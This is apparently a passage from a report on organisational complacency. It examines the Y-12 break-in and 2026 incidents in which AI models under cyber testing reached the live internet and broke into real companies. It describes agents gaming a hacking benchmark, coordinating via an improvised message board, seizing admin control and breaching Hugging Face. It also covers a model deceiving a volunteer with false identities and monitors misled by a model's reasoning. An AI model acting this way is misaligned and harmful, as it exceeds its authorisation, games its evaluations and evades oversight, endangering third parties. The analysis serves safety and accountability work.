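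Managers had also relied on the guards and the equipment to make up for each other. Officials said that planned cuts in security spending reflected a smaller site and better technology, and the security contractor responded by reducing patrols. Yet the plan was to send guards when the technology broke. Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of degraded equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the failures, although they could have done so and the list gave them reason to. The inquiry describes no decision to accept the combined risk, so the managers meet the conditions for complacency more clearly than the officers on duty that night.

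The site received good ratings, but federal quarterly reports drew on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and higher officials based their own ratings on those reports. A separate federal assessment in May 2012 found that the systems had a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarms. Routine checks of the cameras confirmed that they were sending a picture, but not that all their features worked. An unannounced mock intrusion, with safeguards to keep armed guards from shooting the testers, would have tested the sensors, cameras and officers together.

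After the break-in, Y-12 took steps to reduce false alarms and reclassified its cameras as critical equipment. Fewer false alarms are an improvement only if the sensors still detect intruders, because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the sensors less sensitive.

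## AI developers: a partner's test network assumed to be sealed

Most British businesses do not formally review the cyber risks from their suppliers, which may be sensible for a small shop. An AI developer has much more reason to do so when it asks an outside firm to test how well an unreleased model can hack. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet from tests run by the same small firm, Irregular, and got into the systems of real companies.

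### Why developers switch the safeguards off

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how much it could help a criminal hacker. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester invents a company, hides a piece of information (the "flag") on a simulated network, and instructs the model to break in and fetch it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has run such tests since February 2025, starting with a set of 40. It also uses outside partners, because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and an independent view of its models.

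AI models sold to the public come with safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous activity. To measure what the model itself can do, testers turn off the classifiers, which would otherwise block some of the activity being tested. The developer can also use the results to judge how strong the safeguards need to be.

Anthropic writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that turning off the classifiers "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". If the classifiers would miss one attack in a hundred, and fail independently of the barrier around the test network, then without them the barrier has to fail a hundredth as often to give the same protection. When a partner runs the network, the developer relies entirely on the partner's assurance that the barrier is that reliable.

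### The open connection

Frenkel's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv start-up founded in 2023 with about 45 employees. Anthropic's prompts for Irregular's exercises told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online.

Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with its partner in one passage and a misconfiguration in another. A written specification would help if the two companies had different ideas of how the network should be set up. If they agreed but someone set it up wrongly, the network would be open despite a correct specification. Trying to connect to the outside from within the test network would reveal either fault.

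The July account describes three incidents in six runs. In four, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its invented target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model, also unable to reach its target, searched online for other targets and broke into one company's application.

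Anthropic found these incidents only after a competitor's disclosure. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching the records of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

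Until then, the lack of complaints had been very weak evidence that the tests were safe, because these victims had not detected the intrusions and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had watched the logs closely enough to find them.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its automated search in July had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January 2026, whereas the July account had put the earliest incident in April. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and reported no other case as severe. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the developer's own search with its own model. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

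### Checks that could have caught it

Anthropic lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Someone could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, or monitored the logs during them. Both companies could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. A clearer prompt about which systems Claude was allowed to attack might also have helped.

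The first of these checks is by far the easiest. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at one in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of coming across an incident. But an open connection exists whether or not the model uses it, so a technician could probably have found it in minutes by trying to open a public website from the test machine.

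Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because the models are supposed to carry out attacks, so ordinary security tools raise alarms constantly. This is a good reason not to rely on tools that judge whether an action looks malicious. But on a network meant to be sealed, any connection to an outside address is already a fault, so a monitor only has to check where the traffic is going. Monitoring is much harder when a tester allows internet access on purpose, because harmless and harmful traffic then leave by the same route.

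Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also fail by relying on the model's explanation without verifying it. Anthropic tested some new monitors on the incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitors treated the harm as unreal.

Anthropic had relied on the same explanations in July, when it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its researchers had re-run the models from points in the original transcripts. Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but it continued its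 attack in most of the re-runs. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. These findings make the open connection more serious, because a model's restraint was one of the few defences left once the network had failed.

### Why an invented target looked harmless

In its July account, Anthropic says that a test range with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", because nothing inside it is real. This assumption is reasonable if the only threat is an intruder stealing something from the range, but the range also needs barriers to stop attacks launched inside it from reaching real systems outside.

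Anthropic ran the evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so a misbehaving model could not easily harm the company. Other people on the internet had no equivalent protection and did not know that the tests were taking place. As with the bomb detectors and the cladding, the people who could have checked were not the ones most at risk if the assumption was wrong.

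Irregular identifies a similar gap in the available tools. Most security systems protect an organisation from outsiders, and sometimes from its own staff, but few protect outsiders from a capable model that the organisation is running. This helps explain why the usual precautions fell short, but not why nobody tested the connection, since that required no new tools.

### Four developers, one supplier

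On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI (2026), one of them exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says this closely resembles Anthropic's case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar incident involving Meta, whose model broke into a real company whose website used the invented company's name.

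During one of Irregular's tests in May, Google's Gemini model entered protected systems at three companies. The case became public only in September. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed it after a story in the Wall Street Journal.

| Developer | Known date of the incidents | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and others from April | 30 July, with a fourth incident in September |
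| OpenAI | Not published | 4 August |
| Meta | Not published | By 7 August |
| Google | May 2026 | 18 September, after a press report |

The developers' victim counts cannot be added together, because models from several developers attacked the same domain. OpenAI states that the Hugging Face intrusion was separate from these tests, although Frenkel's article presents it as part of Irregular's testing. The distinction matters because OpenAI's models broke through a barrier to reach Hugging Face, whereas the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open. Axios corrected its first story on Anthropic, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to clarify that the models had not "escaped".

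The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), written before Google's case was known, calls the incidents a single point of failure in how developers test their models. That describes how far the fault spread, but it is harder to establish whether sharing a supplier also made the developers less likely to check its network. A developer could reasonably assume that a firm with such demanding customers had already been inspected. If every customer assumes this, the supplier can have an excellent reputation even though nobody has inspected its network.

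Customers who share a supplier may each check less because they rely on the others, like the two commanders responsible for one fence. If a single customer would have a 30% chance of checking the network, four customers acting independently would be less likely to produce at least one check only if each one's chance fell below about 8.5%. Above that level, sharing a supplier makes a check more likely, but all four benefit only if the customer that finds a fault tells the supplier and the supplier tells the others.

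It is plausible but unproven that the developers relied on one another's use of Irregular. No developer has said that it skipped a check because others used the company. Each may have thought the tests harmless, in which case they would have behaved the same way with four separate suppliers.

The warning spread quickly once someone checked. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that Google's case had the same cause as the others, and reports that Irregular told all affected developers in late July. If Anthropic had found its January incident at the time and reported it to Irregular, the firm could probably have closed the connection before Google's test in May.

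A commentary in SC Media proposes putting this exchange of warnings into contracts. The evaluator would have to keep a dated record of the network settings for each run and notify every customer whose tests had used a faulty environment, even if it discovered the fault during someone else's test. The commentary also notes that a contract promising isolation is not evidence that the network is isolated. With the dated records, a developer could at least find out which of its past tests the fault had affected.

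Google told reporters that it had not needed to announce its incident, because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped before doing further damage. This is a weak reason, because the model had already entered three companies' systems, and the fact that it stopped there doesn't show whether the network was sealed. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) had written in August, in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, that the public knew of such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. The public learned of Google's incident from a newspaper. Other incidents may remain unknown, and Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that disclosure determines which cases researchers can study.

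### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular's August account concentrates on the invented company name. The firm normally checks that such a name does not belong to a real company or website, but it missed this one. It attributes the mistake to human oversight and to the domain not being widely known. The account also describes the pressure of testing a model before release, which usually means running at least thousands of simulations, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

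The firm now plans to document each test's setup with its customers and to check names again before every run, because someone may register a matching domain after the test is designed. It is also creating an internal team to challenge the firm's assumptions about containment. A better name check would have removed one target but left the connection open. Neither the software package nor the research model's attack depended on the shared name.

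The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports the objections of several security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that Irregular gave no dates, didn't name the people responsible for the repairs and offered no way to verify improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before it sold testing services.

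Woodward also argued that Irregular had given three incompatible causes for the name clash: a mistake by staff, an obscure domain and a possible later registration. This criticism is overstated. The first two causes are compatible, because staff can easily miss an obscure domain in a careless search, and Irregular mentioned later registrations as a general lesson rather than as the cause of this incident.

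He had better grounds for questioning how Irregular counted the incidents. The firm maintains that the cases its customers disclosed were "not materially separate incidents" and that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic, however, wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. One misconfiguration could have caused all three, but the name clash in one scenario cannot explain the other two. Outsiders cannot judge how widespread the fault was because they still do not know how many of Irregular's scenarios were online or for how long.

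### Were the developers complacent?

The case meets the first condition because Anthropic's protection depended on the belief that the network was sealed. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, and that it had turned them off on the understanding that there was no internet access.

The second condition is that there was a reason to check at the time. The case is weaker here than in Algiers, where officials received repeated warnings, because neither company has published an earlier warning that this connection was open. But there were other reasons to check. Developers run these tests because they do not yet know what a new model can do. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests, so customers had reason to ask which setting applied to theirs. Anthropic had also reported that an earlier model, Claude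 Mythos Preview, had acted recklessly, including by searching for users' credentials. These facts justified a brief connection test, though perhaps not an expensive investigation.

Such a test was feasible, and neither company ran one that revealed the fault, so the third condition is met. The fourth is also met, because neither company could have accepted the risk of an open connection it did not know about. Anthropic had knowingly accepted the risk of testing without product safeguards, but only inside a sealed environment.

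On this evidence, both Irregular and Anthropic were complacent about the network. Irregular had the better opportunity to find the fault, because it built the environment. Anthropic chose to run its models there without safeguards, and has since written that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Any judgement of OpenAI, Meta and Google would be less certain, because they have disclosed less about what they asked Irregular or checked beforehand.

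### A test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July 2026, although its testers knew the models had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had allowed this access so that the models would have the same resources as a capable human attacker. They had also turned off the developers' classifiers.

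Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

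About 8% of AISI's runs went wrong, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 simulations at Irregular. These rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the two organisations' methods were, because the tasks and the mix of models differed, and AISI counted actions that fell well short of a break-in. In some runs, an error in AISI's instructions also made the task appear impossible by the intended route, which may have led the models to try other routes.

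AISI noticed the problem much sooner. On 28 July, its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the monitoring was not designed for the exercise, and the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. A system that monitored the runs in real time could have blocked it sooner.

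AISI accepted the risk of an open internet connection because it had judged that, for earlier generations of models, the added realism was worth the danger. It now admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. AISI does not say who made the original decision or whether they recorded their reasons, so the fourth condition remains partly unresolved. Even a carefully recorded decision about weaker models would not have covered Mythos 5.

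AISI also had a recent reason to reconsider the risk, because its runs began four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Although that attack started from a network that was supposed to be isolated, it showed that a model in a hacking test could attack real organisations in pursuit of its task. AISI had a safer option in the fine-grained network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. By the time the runs began, accepting the risk had become complacent, at least about the newest models.

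AISI now intends to require a justification whenever a test needs internet access, instead of allowing it by default. This makes it harder for an old decision to carry over unnoticed to a more capable model.

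## AI developers: warnings inside the company and harm outside it

In Irregular's tests, the companies learned that the connection was open only after the harm. At OpenAI, an internal team saw the company's models reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the models broke into Hugging Face.

Almost everything known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a shorter article on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the models did. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They agreed beforehand not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they damage the company, but no outsider has checked what it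 left out.

### From a note in May to an outage in July

OpenAI trains and tests its models as agents, which use computer tools to work through tasks on their own. Each agent has a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could fetch software from an internal service that did. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training could not reach a file it needed and left a note on that service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

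Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. Agents kept using the service in both ways through June.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. They also recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

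Late on 4 July, the service broke down under the agents' heavy use. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. Agents had done this on 26 June. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early the next day, and they soon set up a new message board.

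The leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet one team had seen it in May, and responders had identified it eight days before the leaders began their own inquiry.

In Turner's incubation period, people overlook warnings about a hazard. The hazard need not change during that time, but at OpenAI it grew. The research model that later drove the intrusion was in training while agents could reach the message board and the internet. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. In one of the training runs behind this model, agents began to probe restrictions more often. Leaving the problem alone in May therefore probably made the model more likely to repeat the behaviour in July.

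### The intrusion and the search for its source

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests.

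The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had found an answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, and many of them continued for days after finding an answer that would have passed.

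The agent that left the note of 12 May also had a task it could not complete. If someone had asked then why agents were leaving notes, they would probably have found the unsolvable tasks as well as the gap in the sandbox.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, apparently built on a tool for security research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected the disclosure with the agents that had broken into its software service less than two weeks earlier. The disclosure gave any company testing hacking agents a good reason to search its own logs, although it did not point to OpenAI in particular, since many organisations run such agents.

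OpenAI found the link through a separate alert. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring detected unusual activity inside the company's network. Agents there then read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert. Later that month, AISI stopped its runs within an hour of its own alert.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered on 20 July that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked for help cancelling them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI made its role public the following day.

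Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that got out of the laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. Lack of intent may matter a great deal in court, but an organisation can still be complacent without it.

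### Where OpenAI expected the danger

Besides the classifiers, the models OpenAI's customers use have standing instructions to stay within their task, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of the company's internal tests, including the ones behind the intrusion, lacked these protections.

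As in Irregular's tests, OpenAI had a good reason to turn the classifiers off, and perhaps to leave out instructions that make a model cautious. But this does not explain why it had no monitors reading the agents' reasoning and alerting staff, because monitoring an agent does not lower its score. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents.

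This pattern suggests OpenAI expected danger mainly from people who might misuse a released model, and from agents working on its own code. A research model that only a few employees could use must have looked safer, since no criminal could give it instructions. OpenAI writes that its network controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". The test itself should have cast doubt on that understanding, because ExploitGym measures whether a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, and the sandbox depended on software that might contain such weaknesses.

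OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring methods after studying what these agents did. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. If monitors catch 90% of dangerous runs but staff stop only one in three of those, they stop 30% of all dangerous runs. The staff who received the alert on 27 June correctly identified the activity but let the test continue.

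### The alerts at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to recognise the attack from separate signals in its security data. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions the company later reconstructed took place on the weekend of 11 and 12 July, according to daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that this was not guaranteed before.

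A single signal may prove very little. Suppose an intruder is active in one hour out of 10,000, and a certain kind of odd event is ten times as likely in that hour as in an ordinary one. One such event raises the chance of an intruder to only about 0.1%, but five independent ones in the same hour raise it to about 91%. A person or program has to connect the five, and Hugging Face writes that it eventually found the intrusion by correlating signals in this way. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* also treats the difficulty of seeing what agents are doing as perhaps the main lesson.

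The evidence that Hugging Face was complacent is weak. Its signals came during the attack, whereas OpenAI's began weeks earlier, and it has described no previous warning that its alerting was too slow. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first obtained secrets from one of its servers, and told the public three days later.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This became known only in August, and the Australian government was notified on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

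The slow discovery and the slow notice need separate explanations. An organisation that does not expect an intrusion may miss one because it does not look, which is complacency if it had a reason to look. Once it has discovered the intrusion, a belief that the threat is low no longer explains a delay. The notice came between ten and forty days after the discovery, depending on when in August the discovery was made. Investigators need time to establish what an agent did, but a provisional warning would have let the portal's operators examine their own records in the meantime. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its suspicions on the day it formed them.

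Who could have prevented the access depends on how the agent was being used. In training or testing, the developer chooses the task and the network connection and can monitor both. In public use, a customer sets the task, so the developer relies more on the protections built into the product.

### A pause after early incidents

In another case, OpenAI stopped work before it led to a comparable disaster. On 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion, it disclosed that early incidents had led it to pause internal use of a model designed to work for long periods. Someone with the authority to pause its use had treated those incidents as a reason to do so.

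This suggests that OpenAI did not ignore every warning about its unreleased models. It also makes the decision of 27 June harder to explain, since the company was evidently willing to interrupt work on a model. The difference may be partly that its monitors covered most internal use of coding agents but not the ExploitGym runs. Employees who work beside an agent can also see when it does something strange, while in an automated test with thousands of agents, nobody may be watching any particular one.

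### Which explanation fits

OpenAI had tested the original sandbox, and the models' abilities may have been greater than anyone could reasonably have expected. This is a fair defence of the sandbox, but it no longer works for July. In April, few people would have predicted that hundreds of separate agents would organise themselves to break into another company. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation, and the weaknesses they used were previously unknown. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the incident "absolutely wild". By July, however, staff had seen agents communicating, reaching the internet and moving through the network, and had found an administrator-level break-in.

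The tests resumed on 7 July, two days after responders discovered that break-in. The responders had closed the known route but had not learned how the agents were cooperating. Haste would explain this, but neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a deadline, and the company never intended to release the model that drove the intrusion. After 20 July it removed the service from its test network, kept ExploitGym switched off and paused some training of its newest models. It could evidently tolerate delays once it thought them necessary, although, as at Camp Bastion, people accept burdens after a disaster that they would have refused before.

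Unclear ownership of warnings is the best-supported explanation. An internal team, the on-call staff and the leaders of the July response each had part of the information, which is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Researchers who study model behaviour might find an agent that leaves notes for other agents interesting without seeing it as a security breach. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety or security incident. Its new rules address the unclear ownership by setting out which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart.

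Even so, ownership does not explain the advice of 27 June. The responders had received the warning, investigated it and identified the message board, so the reporting lines did not prevent them from seeing the danger. They apparently judged it small. OpenAI has not published their reasons, but they may have thought the activity was confined to the research network.

Complacency is compatible with these explanations, since unclear ownership and haste can both leave a belief unchecked. The first condition is met because OpenAI's protection depended on the belief that the sandboxes kept agents apart and offline. There were strong reasons to check this belief. Forbidden internet access showed directly that a barrier had failed, which made it much clearer evidence than the vague intelligence reports about Manda Bay. A check was also feasible, because on 5 July responders had the service's stored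 files and could have searched them for the agents' messages, or asked other teams whether they had seen anything similar.

The advice not to stop the test comes closest to an accepted risk. But OpenAI has not published the reasons for it, and the leaders who allowed testing to resume could not have accepted a danger they did not understand. On this evidence, OpenAI was complacent from 27 June, most clearly when it restarted the tests. Its conduct in late May is harder to judge without knowing what the internal team reported. OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its article of the same day says "should have". The stronger wording fits the events of late June and July better.

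OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, responders seem to have let a test continue unless they had a reason to stop it. If the alert of 27 June had been rated that severe, the new rule would have required a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule will be harder to keep if the monitors produce many false alarms, as Y-12's sensors reportedly did, because each one would interrupt an experiment unless staff dismissed it within 30 minutes.

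## AI developers: low-risk judgements and what outside reviewers made of them

OpenAI has not explained why its responders let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June. Developers do sometimes publish their reasons for thinking their models pose little danger. Anthropic does this in risk reports and lets outside reviewers examine part of the evidence. Under the four conditions for complacency, such a report could turn an unchecked belief into an accepted risk, because someone with authority has recorded the reasons. The reasons must still be sound, and readers outside the company need a way to check them.

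### How a risk report reaches a verdict

A risk report starts from threat models, which describe ways a developer's AI models could contribute to a catastrophe. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, identifies four in the 186-page report Anthropic published that month. One is misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Another is automated R&D, in which AI speeds up research, including AI research, until people can no longer manage the results. The other two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones.

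For each route, the developer argues that at least one step is unlikely. In simplified form:

P(catastrophe) = P(model is able) × P(attempt | able) × P(safeguards fail | attempt)

Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of being able to do the harm, that a capable model has a 1% chance of attempting it, and that safeguards miss one attempt in ten. The overall risk is then 0.05%, which a developer might call "very low". A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence for that judgement, because even if the true risk were 1% a year, there would be a 99% chance that no catastrophe happened that year. Reviewers therefore have to examine each of the three estimates.

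According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 rated the risk "very low but not negligible" and argued that the assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Reusing an assessment saves work, but the scope has to be narrow enough to exclude models with new abilities. AISI had no such limit in force when it gave its newest models the internet access it had considered acceptable for weaker ones.

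In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated R&D was also "low", but ai.rud.is found less conviction behind it, because models had saturated the best task-based tests. If a model fails 40 tasks out of 100, the failures show some limits of its ability. Once it solves all 100, the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is unable to do the harm, and has to rely more on the other steps.

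A developer that raises its own risk ratings is evidently still questioning them. However, the same report disclosed that one of the safeguards behind an earlier rating had been partly missing. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed this gap when it issued its February 2026 report. It later raised its rating of the risk from known weapons.

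If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, but 5% of them arrive by a route it does not cover, about 6% get through instead of 1%. The real effect may have been smaller, because contractors are probably less likely than the public to make such requests. But Anthropic could have checked the filter by sending a forbidden test request through the contractors' system. Although it has not described any earlier warning of the gap, a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons is important enough to test on every route even without a warning. On this evidence, Anthropic was complacent about where its filters were running.

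Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic chose to publish it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, in the newsletter thezvi, describes the August document as moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic did not silently omit the worst. Readers of the public version can do little to test that assumption.

### What METR could see

METR, an independent evaluation organisation, can test Anthropic's low-risk judgements to some extent, because Anthropic has repeatedly given it material that the public cannot read. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement with the report concerned evaluation awareness. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it would not attempt harm elsewhere.

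METR was more critical of the February risk report's section on automated R&D, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low. Its reviewers wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". This criticism of the argument leaves open whether the risk was in fact very low. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

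According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR reviewed the August report in October and questioned its methodology but agreed that the risk was low. This agreement carries more weight because METR had rejected the reasoning behind an earlier verdict, so it was evidently willing to withhold approval.

In a second project, METR researchers examined how fast Anthropic's research was moving. They spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing internal data and interviewing employees, and also read a private version of the August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes their conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as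 a year earlier.

The estimate comes partly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. It warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as without AI. That figure is much weaker evidence because people struggle to judge how long their work would otherwise have taken.

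In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's researchers had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. He also points out that someone who saw only the released models could still argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump. The acceleration is clearer when the unreleased models are included, which outsiders could not do.

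#### Low risk and an early warning

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the October review. thezvi quotes her as writing that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed", referring to a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what the company's models can do. METR was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but Cotra had not worked on the investigation, and this was her own reading of METR's report and the policy.

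Her reading is compatible with METR's view that the risk is low, because preparations may need to start while the danger is still low. A town may start preparing for a flood when the river reaches four metres, although the water will not enter any houses until it reaches six. If AI is speeding up AI research, a verdict based on evidence up to mid-July may also go out of date sooner than the one before it.

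Anthropic does not meet the conditions for complacency about the pace of its research, because it arranged the check itself. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that the company had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against the policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, its response will be the next test of whether it is complacent.

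#### Who could remove the evidence

McCandlish said that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. He accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster too.

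The second reason is serious because publishing the details might increase the risk that METR was studying. But withholding them means that outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust. thezvi notes that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's judgement without making the details public.

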